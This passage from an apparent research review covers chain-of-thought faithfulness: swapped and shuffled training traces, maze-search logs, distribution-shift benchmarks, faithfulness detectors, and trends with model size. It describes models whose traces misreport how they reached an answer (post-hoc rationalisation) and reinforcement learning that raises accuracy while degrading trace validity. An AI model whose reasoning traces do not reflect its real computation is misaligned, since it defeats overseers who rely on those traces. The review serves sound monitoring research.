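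| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 81.7% for swapped traces is high partly because more than a third of the problems in that test take three operations or fewer. The model got nearly all of the shortest problems right, 30% of those with eleven operations, and 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems, it did little better than always answering 0. It also did worse than the model that wrote no trace, so the swapped traces don't seem to have helped. In one example, a bass has 11 of a certain bone, a shark has the same number of another, and the question is how many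 bones the shark has. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings in canned broth, in which every quantity was 0. It then correctly answered 11, so it must have worked out the answer some other way.

With the first 30% of sentences in its traces shuffled, the model got 75% of the fifteen-operation problems right, three times as many as the model without traces. One of its traces begins with an unreadable jumble of words, letters and numbers. Later steps take two correct values, 13 and 22, from the jumble and use them properly, so the answer probably depends on text that no reader could follow.

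The result for 10% shuffling is less surprising given that about 79% of the text is still an ordinary solution. The shuffling affects the other 21%, rather than 10%, because it always covers whole sentences. All these traces fail because the opening doesn't parse, so the failures don't show whether the later steps are correct. The small advantage over the model trained on correct traces is well within the differences between training runs, which reached ten percentage points.

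These experiments show that a trace's validity and its usefulness can differ. A model can solve short problems while writing nonsense, and it can use a trace that is partly unreadable. But on deep problems, only models with mostly intact traces did well, which fits the argument that a model has to write down calculations too long for a single pass.

### Does the model plan its solution?

Ye and colleagues support their more favourable reading with several kinds of evidence. Their deeper problems have at least 90 trillion possible solution templates, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to memorise. The models also wrote the shortest possible solution almost every time, leaving out quantities that the answer didn't depend on. This requires a model to identify the necessary quantities before it reaches them. Probes on the activations supported this explanation. Before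 the model had written anything, they predicted whether it would need a given quantity with 99.8% accuracy at 15 operations and 94.7% at 23.

Puduppully and colleagues object that the training traces are also as short as possible, so the model may be imitating them. They trained another model on traces that work out every quantity in the problem. On fifteen-operation problems, 40% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% of the original model's. This shows that models copy the style of their training traces, but a model that plans well could still work out every quantity because its training traces did.

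Puduppully and colleagues' other test is more informative. Every training problem asks about the end of the chain, the one quantity that nothing else depends on, so a model could leave out the walruses by working towards that quantity without considering the question. To check whether models do this, they changed the question and kept the rest of the problem. If the salt marsh problem asked for the salivary glands in each manatee, for example, steps 4 and 5 would be unnecessary.

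Changing the question in twenty-operation problems raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities belonged to the original question's chain, so the model does tend to work towards the end. But more than 90% of the correct solutions still left out everything that the new question didn't require, which a model that ignored the question couldn't have done. Puduppully and colleagues' claim that minimality fails in this test is therefore too strong.

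Neither study establishes whether the traces are faithful, and Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure this. If the model really added 7 to the number of cells in each owl, its trace is faithful but invalid, like the lucky trace for Maya's pens.

Ye and colleagues' probes offer some support for this possibility. In solutions with wrong answers, the researchers found the first quantity that the model shouldn't have computed at that point. In roughly half of these cases, the probe had also wrongly marked the quantity as the right one to compute next, compared with an error rate of about 1% or 2% over all quantities. Many of the written mistakes therefore matched mistakes in the activations. Nobody has run the same comparison on correct answers with invalid traces, though. The trace about canned peas is a clearer case, because nothing in it could have produced the number 11.

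### Searching for a path through a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had earlier found a similar separation in models trained to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The training traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it could visit next. It always visits the cell on the list with the lowest total of steps taken to reach it plus distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. The log records each cell that A* adds to the list and each one it visits. A program replays the log and rejects it if, for example, it records a visit to a cell that isn't on the list.

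In one experiment, they trained a model with about 380 million parameters on mazes whose logs were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on shorter and longer ones:

| Length of the correct log | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
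| 4,000 to 4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Mazes with logs under 1,000 tokens were also outside the training range, but they had the highest share of valid traces. Unfamiliar lengths therefore reduced validity only when the mazes were also harder. In the letter puzzles, by contrast, models failed on strings both shorter and longer than those in training.

An unfamiliar layout can make a model fail even on an easy maze. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on ordinary mazes on 100 grids with no walls. It found a correct path in only 5 of them, and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on mazes without loops. On new mazes of that type, all its correct paths came with valid traces. On cave-like mazes with loops and open spaces, it found a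 correct path 53.4% of the time, and only 33.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. The caves don't seem to be inherently harder, since before fine-tuning the model solved 14.5% of them and only 1.3% of the mazes without loops.

Another of their small models was an exception. It was trained on grids with randomly placed walls, and its traces were valid for 81% of its correct paths on that type of grid and for between 85% and 93% on four unfamiliar types. Its accuracy fell on three of those four types, so the mazes it could still solve may have been the easier ones.

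Swapped traces worked much better for mazes than for arithmetic. On the familiar type of maze, a small model trained on traces from unrelated mazes found 83.3% of paths, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on random-wall mazes scored 95.4% when its training traces were swapped and 62.1% when they were correct. The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces.

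Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in what makes a new problem hard. An unfamiliar maze changes the layout within a grid of the same size, while a deeper arithmetic problem requires a longer series of calculations, which the model may have to write down. They also cite earlier experiments in which meaningless filler text improved accuracy on some tasks. The small maze models might have benefited similarly from irrelevant logs. But Qwen3-8B found 99.7% of paths in mazes of the familiar type after training without logs, so logs of any kind may help only models that would otherwise struggle to learn the task.

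The final path doesn't always come from the log, even when the log is valid. In about 8% of the responses from the small model trained on ordinary mazes, the log followed all the rules of A*, but the model then gave a different path from the one in the log. This is more direct evidence of a gap between trace and answer than an invalid step is, because the model didn't use the result it had just written.

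Rewarding only correct paths sometimes raised accuracy while making valid traces less common. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on random walls found 89.1% of paths on its own type of grid, up from 56.2%, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on ordinary mazes, accuracy rose and the share of valid traces stayed at about 98%. Zhang and colleagues rewarded valid steps as well as correct answers on their arithmetic problems. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, this raised the share of solutions with both correct steps and a correct answer by 4 to 5 percentage points.

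## Testing for distribution shift when the training data are unknown

The researchers who trained small models on letter puzzles, arithmetic and mazes generated the training data themselves, so they knew which test problems were unfamiliar. Outsiders can't be sure which problems are unfamiliar to a commercial model, because companies don't publish their training data. They can sometimes show that a model has seen a question, for example by giving it the beginning and getting it to recite the rest. But a model that can't recite a question may still have trained on a translation, a reworded copy or another problem with the same solution. Even someone with all the data would need a rule for how similar a test question must be to a training question to count as familiar.

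Researchers therefore use substitutes for comparing inputs directly with the training data, but Shen and colleagues don't say which substitute they used to divide their biomedical questions.

### Five substitutes applied to one problem

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different Li) includes a word problem about a hunter named Rick. Last night he killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and three times as many wolves as cougars. How many animals did he kill in total? The answer is 73, with 25 animals last night and 12 cougars and 36 wolves today. In the trace shown in the paper, the model multiplies 3 by 3 instead of 3 by 12 to get today's wolves, and answers 46.

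| Substitute | Applied to Rick's problem | What it assumes | Does difficulty change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different subject or benchmark | Replace the animals with milligrams of two drugs; the answer is still 73 | The model has seen fewer problems like this on the new subject | Not here, but usually when researchers switch benchmarks |
| Question written after training ended | Write a new story with similar arithmetic | Nothing in the training data closely resembles it | Depends on how well the writer matches the original |
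| Altered public problem | Change the counts to 14 wolves and 22 cougars; the answer is 112 | The model has seen the original but not this version | Slightly harder arithmetic |
| Rarity in an open corpus | Use numbers that are rarer in the corpus, such as 123 wolves and 178 cougars; the answer is 1,001 | What is rare in the corpus is rare in the model's training data | Harder arithmetic |
| Perplexity | Keep the problem and measure how well a model predicts its words | Text that is hard to predict is unfamiliar | No, but hard problems may also be harder to predict |

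Changing the subject is the easiest substitute to use because it requires no calculation, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Moving from school arithmetic to graduate chemistry, for example, also changes the knowledge required, the format and the number of steps. The drug version of Rick's problem avoids these other changes, but milligrams may be as familiar as cougars to a model trained on many medical papers.

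Researchers who test a model on new questions compare the date the questions were written with the model's stated training cutoff, and they have to assume that the cutoff covers every stage of training. The new questions in GSM1K mirror the style and complexity of GSM8K to keep the difficulty similar, but this also makes them familiar in form. Testing on such a set can show whether a model has memorised particular questions, but not how it handles a new type of problem.

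### GSM-Symbolic and its successors

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) created the best-known altered problems, *GSM-Symbolic*, by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and adding conditions to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the 5,000 problems to 25 models. Twenty-one models scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the altered ones. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

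Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. In a separate test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. For Rick's problem, such a clause could be "five of the wolves were smaller than average".

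*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the numbers in the altered problems were systematically larger than the originals, although the problems' creators had tried to keep them close. Its measure adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a problem. Rick's original problem scores log 15, or about 1.2, because its other numbers are written as words. The version with 14 wolves and 22 cougars scores 2.5, and the one with 123 and 178 scores 4.3. The measure also depends on notation, since writing "10 wolves" instead of "ten wolves" adds 1 without changing the arithmetic.

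Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and accounted for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change between original and altered problems. In 5 of these, the change was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats, and the size of the numbers explained half of the cases that remained. But with only 100 original problems, this test could easily miss a modest drop. The agreement among 21 models isn't strong evidence of memorisation either, because they all answered the same 100 originals, so easier numbers would have helped all of them.

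Later benchmarks vary more than names and numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes, which keep the solution method, from hard ones, which require a different method and harder skills. A hard change to Rick's problem might give the total of 73 and ask how many cougars Rick killed last night, which takes algebra. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps GSM8K's stories but redefines the four arithmetic signs in the prompt. In one example, a + b means a + b − 2. If only the plus sign changed, the answer to Rick's problem would be 67, because the solution has three additions. A model can't have memorised that answer, but it also has to do more work to reach it.

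*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses 4,473 test items made from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic. Six kinds of change, such as rewording, typing errors and irrelevant sentences, preserve the answer and have up to five levels of severity. A seventh makes the question unanswerable. The models tested were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small Phi-4-mini, all from 2024 or 2025.

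The stronger models handled changes to wording, spelling and layout well. When Golsefid added conflicting instructions, such as a fake administrator's order, all four models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy at some level of severity. They also tended to calculate an answer when a problem had an impossible premise. Neither failure is clearly due to unfamiliarity; a model that obeys the fake order, for example, may still understand the arithmetic.

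Researchers still use GSM-Symbolic. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved 52.9% of the benchmark's problems before further training and 79.6% after training that focused on the logical relations between quantities. All the models in that comparison still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) also uses the benchmark and counts a problem as solved only if the final number is exactly right.

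### Rarity in an open training corpus

Researchers can count how often a word or number appears in a corpus only if they can search it. Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with fully open, indexed training data, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia solved under 5% of GSM8K. They therefore used OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and made its test problems rarer in three ways:

- Multiply each number by one random prime and add another. With 11 and 13, ten wolves become 11 × 10 + 13 = 123.
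- Divide each number by 100, so that Rick kills 0.1 wolves and 0.15 cougars.
- Write the numbers in binary, so that ten wolves become 1010.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. All three changes also make the arithmetic harder, and accuracy fell almost as much (from 89.8% to 39.3%) when the model only had to evaluate the equations, without the stories. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the calculations. Rare tasks aren't always harder, though. When the model wrote out its steps, it capitalised book titles correctly 26.7% of the time, but scored 53.1% on the unusual task of capitalising the first letter of the last word.

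Li and colleagues also scored individual tokens in the traces. One of their scores is the correlation between two rankings of the model's 20 most probable next tokens. The first ranking uses the model's probabilities, and the second uses how often each token follows the preceding words in the corpus. In one trace, the model miscounted a fruit in a list and wrote that it appeared 5 times. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the corpus, and the score was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1.

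Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on the rare versions. Li and colleagues interpret this as a model falling back on familiar patterns that don't fit the problem. Their method can help find errors, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

Another approach is to keep the questions the same and change the training data, so that the questions can't become harder. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models with 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different corpus. It measures how rare the words of a test are in each corpus by averaging −log₂ of their frequencies, so a higher number means rarer words:

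| Training corpus | Average rarity of the test's words | Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 bits | 73.65% |
| DCLM | 11.55 bits | 70.20% |
| C4 | 11.65 bits | 60.77% |

Accuracy falls as the words get rarer, but not in proportion. The corpora also differ in quality, which could affect both columns. More than 99.9% of the test's vocabulary appears in every corpus, so checking only whether a model has seen the words would not be informative.

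### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. A researcher testing Rick's problem would compute the model's perplexity on the problem's text and compare it with the perplexity on other problems.

A high perplexity may have nothing to do with the reasoning a question requires. Misspelling "wolves" would raise the perplexity but leave the problem the same. Changing "three fewer cougars" to "three fewer wolves" might barely affect the perplexity, although the new question requires a different calculation. Researchers also need the probabilities that the model gives to the words of the question, which many commercial services don't provide. If they use an open model instead, they measure how familiar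 the question is to that model rather than to the one they are studying.

Filtering by perplexity can also help keep altered text natural. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps an altered GSM8K reasoning step only if the perplexity ratio is at most 1.5, but allows a ratio of up to 3.5 for logic and bracket-matching tasks.

### Answers or traces?

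Most of these studies can't show whether traces become less faithful on unfamiliar problems, because they scored only answers. This is true of Mirzadeh and colleagues, Długosz and colleagues, *From Implicit to Explicit*, *Learning Stratified Policies* and *The Lexical Imprint*. Golsefid also scored answers, but used a judge model to rate responses to unanswerable questions. Li and colleagues examined the traces for errors and signs of memorisation, not faithfulness.

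A fall in accuracy doesn't imply a fall in faithfulness, since a model could give a faithful trace for Rick's 46 and a post-hoc rationalisation for a memorised 73.

### Do faithfulness detectors survive shift?

To measure faithfulness on unfamiliar problems, researchers need a detector that works on them. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, tested six detectors with a procedure called FaithShift, which makes ten kinds of change. Seven should leave a trace's label alone:

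- rewording
- reordering independent steps
- changing the format of a hint
- translation (between English and Turkish)
- changing how much the model may write
- using a different model
- using a different subject area.

The other three should reverse the label: planting a cue that decides the answer, making the trace mention such a cue, and cutting the trace short.

Mohammad and colleagues started with 750 questions from four datasets, including GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, and kept 14,996 traces. They based the labels partly on planted cues, as in a hint test, and partly on expert checks.

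In the table, the first four columns of numbers show how well each detector separates faithful traces from unfaithful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when the correct label stayed the same.

| Detector and what it uses | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing features: mentions of a planted cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31% |
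| Counterfactual: responses to edits of the trace | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 28% |
| Hidden-state probe: final-layer activations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 25% |
| Instance-level: behaviour and activations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 27% |
| Attribution: stability of the model's attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 28% |
| SIFT: activations across layers and steps | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10% |

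The counterfactual detector scored best on familiar data but was among the worst when the language changed. Across the five existing detectors, rewording changed 29% to 36% of verdicts and a new hint format changed 32% to 40%, while reordering steps changed less than 10%.

Some of these changes may be justified, because a different model writes a different trace and may reach its answer in a different way, so its trace may not be equally faithful. Mohammad and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels they judged to be the same, but they acknowledge that the underlying computations could still differ.

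They attribute over 80% of the instability to chance variation in detector training, not to shift. They estimated this by training each detector four times with different random seeds and checking how often the copies disagreed about the same trace. But their figures support that conclusion only for the attribution detector, where chance accounts for 82% of the instability. For the other five detectors, chance accounts for about 30% and shift for about 70%.

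Even this split is doubtful, because it assumes that almost no trace is affected by both. For the biasing-features detector, about 2% of traces would show both effects if the two were independent, but the paper reports 0.04%. Traces with borderline scores should be sensitive to both, which would raise the expected overlap above 2%.

### Why an accurate detector can be unstable

One of the paper's theorems explains how a detector can be accurate and still change its verdicts. Suppose a detector calls a trace faithful if its score is above 0.5, and its score depends partly on the length of the trace. A rewording changes the length and moves the score by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. If 30% of traces have scores within 0.1 of the threshold, half of those will move across it, so at least 15% of verdicts will change. In general:

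share of verdicts changed ≥ ½ × share of traces close enough to the threshold to cross it

This share can be high even for an accurate detector. With a cutoff of 0.5, a detector that scored every faithful trace 0.51 and every unfaithful one 0.49 would be perfectly accurate, but almost any disturbance could change its verdicts.

The theorem assumes that a change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, which may not hold for translation if one language usually takes more words. It also explains little of what Mohammad and colleagues observed. Based on length, it predicts that at least 1.9% of the attribution detector's verdicts will change, but 28.2% did. Changes in meaning were more closely linked to changed verdicts, with a correlation of 0.23. A good rewording shouldn't change the meaning, so some of the pairs may not have been equivalent.

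Another theorem shows that if a faithful and an unfaithful process respond identically to every test, a detector that uses only those responses must give both processes the same score. For example, a detector that only edits steps can't distinguish the plain and backwards traces for Maya's pens.

### The proposed remedy

Mohammad and colleagues propose a detector, also called SIFT. It measures how a model's activations change between layers and between steps, how early they point to the final answer, and how stable the model's attention is. Training penalises the detector for relying on features that predict faithfulness under only some kinds of change. It also abstains when a trace is too different from its training examples.

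SIFT changed its verdict least often, but it abstained on 51% of traces. The traces it abstained on were longer than those it judged (412 tokens against 287 on average), more often translated (38% against 12%) and less often correct (48% against 67%). SIFT therefore tends to abstain on the hard and unfamiliar cases where people most need a verdict.

Mohammad and colleagues found that a simpler remedy, averaging the scores of four copies of the instance-level detector trained with different seeds, worked almost as well as SIFT. The averaged detector scored 0.71 and a single SIFT detector 0.72 on a measure that combines stability, sensitivity to real changes and the share of traces judged. The difference between them was not statistically significant when both judged 70% of traces. The researchers present SIFT as a demonstration rather than as a generally better detector.

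The paper's figures also conflict with one another:

- The combined measure is multiplied by the share of traces judged, so a detector that judges 49% can't score above 0.49. SIFT's reported score is 0.72.
- The main text describes eight models and six detectors, while an appendix describes two small models and two detectors. The number of traces fits two models, since 750 questions in ten conditions give 15,000 traces with two models.
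- The main text reports that SIFT responded correctly to 76% of changes that should reverse the label. An appendix gives 26%, and two of the three kinds of change had only three pairs each.
- The paper reports SIFT results for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, but also explains that SIFT needs activations, which such models don't make available.

The exact failure rates are therefore weak evidence. Testing detectors under distribution shift is still worthwhile, because a detector trained on one kind of trace may not work on another.

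### When the detector changes, not the model

If a detector is less accurate on unfamiliar problems, unfaithfulness can appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose 20% of traces are unfaithful on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. On familiar problems, a detector catches 80% of the unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones, so it flags 16% + 8% = 24% of all traces. On unfamiliar problems, it catches 70% of the unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 30% of the faithful ones, so it flags 14% + 24% = 38%. The measured rate rises by 14 percentage points although the true rate is still 20%. A detector that misses more unfaithful traces on unfamiliar problems could also hide a real rise.

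Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates on the unfamiliar problems:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 20%. But estimating the error rates requires reliable labels for a sample of unfamiliar traces. Mohammad and colleagues suggest collecting 50 to 100 labelled traces from a new model to retrain a detector. If 80 of 100 traces were faithful, the false-alarm rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0 to 36%, even if the catch rate were known exactly.

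The same concern applies to judge models. In Young's comparison of ways to label hint tests, the gap between a phrase search combined with three judges and a single Sonnet judge reached 30.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but Sonnet was the more lenient method for OLMo-3.1-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash. So a judge's bias can depend on which model's traces it labels, and it might also depend on the kind of question.

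The 54-point gap on HLE-Bio is based on human labels rather than an automatic detector's output, but annotators can also become less reliable on unfamiliar material. A step that a specialist would find obvious may look like an unjustified leap to someone else. Automatic methods are little help in checking these labels, since Angdembay and colleagues found that their main signals did little better than guessing on HLE-Bio. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports better results on FaithCoT-Bench from tracking how a model's internal information develops over a trace, but it measures success by agreement with the same human labels.

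Studies that check validity with a program largely avoid this problem. Puduppully and colleagues used a program that applied the same rules to arithmetic problems with 15 and 23 operations, so a less reliable detector can't explain why invalid traces became more common.

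## Model size, instruction tuning and reasoning training

Most experiments on difficulty and unfamiliarity have used only a few models. If larger or more extensively trained models write more reliable traces, a weakness on hard problems might fade as models improve. Results from the four models in FaithCoT-Bench don't show whether this is true, because the two that did better were closed models of undisclosed size. Other researchers have compared models that differ mainly in size, or followed one model through its training, but few also varied the difficulty of the problems.

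### The same answer with and without a trace

The best-known early result on size comes from Lanham and colleagues. They tested a series of Anthropic assistants with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions with a trace and without one, and the researchers measured:

same-answer rate = questions with the same answer both times / all questions

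They treat a high rate as a sign of post-hoc rationalisation, since the trace made no difference to the answer. This uses the answer's dependence on the trace as a proxy for faithfulness. Measuring the rate takes less computation than the two tests it replaces, which they ran on the 175-billion-parameter model by cutting traces short or inserting a mistake. In those tests, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

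On seven of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it did so more often than any other model in the series, including the smaller ones. Writing a trace barely improved the smallest models' accuracy, so Lanham and colleagues suspect that these models aren't capable enough to use one.

They then varied model size and problem difficulty together, using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with two or three digits each. On every type of sum, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a trace. Models of each size also did so more often on the easier types.

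One of the sums was 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34. The largest model's trace adds the numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then gives the total as 492. A model that can do the whole sum in a single pass will answer 492 with or without those lines, but one that can't will probably get it wrong unless it writes down the intermediate totals. Whether the model needs a trace also mattered in the experiments on complex hints, and it explains both results. A larger model may solve a sum in its head that a smaller one has to write out, and any model can do more of an easy sum that way than of a hard one.

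The result therefore doesn't show that larger models misreport their reasoning more often. Suppose a small model has to write 48 before it can work out how many pens Maya has left, while a large model gets 39 at once and then writes the same two lines. The large model looks less faithful on this measure, although its trace may be the afterthought trace, in which every word is true. The large model may also use the written 48 when a trace is available, because giving the same answer with and without the trace shows only that it can reach the answer without it.

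### Why the measure follows accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of public models, including Meta's Llama 2. They found similar trends in some of them, but objected that a weak model may repeat its answer simply because it prefers a certain letter. To correct for this, they asked each question again without a trace, with the options in a different order:

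normalised score = same-answer rate / rate of choosing the same letter after shuffling

Three imaginary models show what this does on four-option questions, if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters:

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with and without a trace | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
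| Always right | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The model that is always right picks the same letter only when the right option happens to stay in place, which is one time in four. The original measure gives it the same score as the model that always picks A. The normalised measure gives them different scores, but it also makes the accurate model look the least faithful of the three, regardless of what its traces contain.

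The real models followed this pattern. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the scores before normalisation (R² = 0.025, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line) but most of it afterwards (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too crude to capture faithfulness.

Their objection also applies to the original measure when models are very accurate, because a model that is right 95% of the time both with and without a trace must give the same answer on at least 90% of questions. Llama 2's scores worsened with size on both versions of the measure, so Lanham and colleagues' observation extends to other models, but it is doubtful whether that observation concerns faithfulness.

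Bentham and colleagues also repeated the addition tasks with Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often on both two-digit and three-digit sums, so they found no sign that the model size with the most changes increases as sums get harder. But Llama 2 came in only three sizes, and they acknowledge that they would have missed a shift between those sizes.

### Newer studies of size

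Later researchers have mostly tested what readers can learn from a model's explanation, not whether the model needed the explanation to reach its answer. Larger models usually do better on these tests.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer changed, a faithful explanation should mention the new word. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether a description of a teacher warning her students in a museum supported the claim that she wanted them to enjoy the trip. When the claim became that she wanted them to "exultantly enjoy" it, the model switched from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation used the new word. In another example, describing a building as greyish made the model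 decide that a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

Within each model family, larger models were better at mentioning the words that mattered and leaving out those that didn't. Siegel and colleagues caution that these were common-sense tasks, on which an accurate model probably uses reasons that people find plausible. A model could therefore do well by giving the usual human reasons, without reporting anything about itself.

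Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its decision about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

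score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, the predictions were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. That is about 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, or 35.6%. The scores for all five families, with each family's models in order from smallest to largest, were:

| Family | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
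| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Qwen 3 improves with each increase in size, while Gemma 3 stops improving after its second-smallest model and the proprietary families show no clear trend. The proprietary models are ordered by product tier because their sizes aren't public. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability.

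Most of these results concern the explanation that a model writes for the user, not its reasoning trace. Qwen 3's traces still helped when used in place of its explanations, but they were less informative. They were also more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help as much by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Qwen 3 scored 34.2% with its own explanations and 31.2% with the replacements, so a model with no access to Qwen's internal processes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Larger models may therefore score higher partly because they are better at explaining in general. But models with higher scores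 also tended to gain more from using their own explanations instead of the replacements, so better self-knowledge could be part of the reason.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest gains with model size. The researchers asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify a text, then edit it as little as possible to change their own classification. For a negative film review, a model might replace "dull" with "engaging". The researchers counted an edit as faithful if the model then classified the new text differently.

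Each doubling in model size was associated with an average gain of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). On film reviews, the rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. But the gains levelled off at larger sizes. With the basic prompt, Qwen's rate on film reviews rose from 22% to 65% between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but only from 92% to 94% between 32 and 72 billion.

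This test doesn't use reasoning traces, and it partly measures writing ability. A small model may fail because it can't produce a coherent edit or because it gives nearly every text the same label, while a large model may succeed because it can make a text sound like a favourable review, which requires no insight into its own decisions. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't try edits written by a different model, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

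### Instruction tuning

Siegel and colleagues tested most of their models in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher than the pretrained ones on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options, but lower on e-SNLI, the set that includes the museum example.

The length of the explanations may account for this. The pretrained models imitated human-written explanations, which were longer than the tuned models' explanations on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI. On both datasets, the models with the shorter explanations did better.

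An invented example shows why explanation length matters. Suppose that 14 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's answer. Short explanations mention 7 of those 14 and 20 of the other 986. Long explanations mention 12 of the 14 and 200 of the others. The long explanations include more of the 14 words, but the correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the short ones. Inserted words rarely change answers in practice (only 1.4% did for Qwen 2.5 72B on another question set), so mentioning irrelevant ones greatly lowers the correlation.

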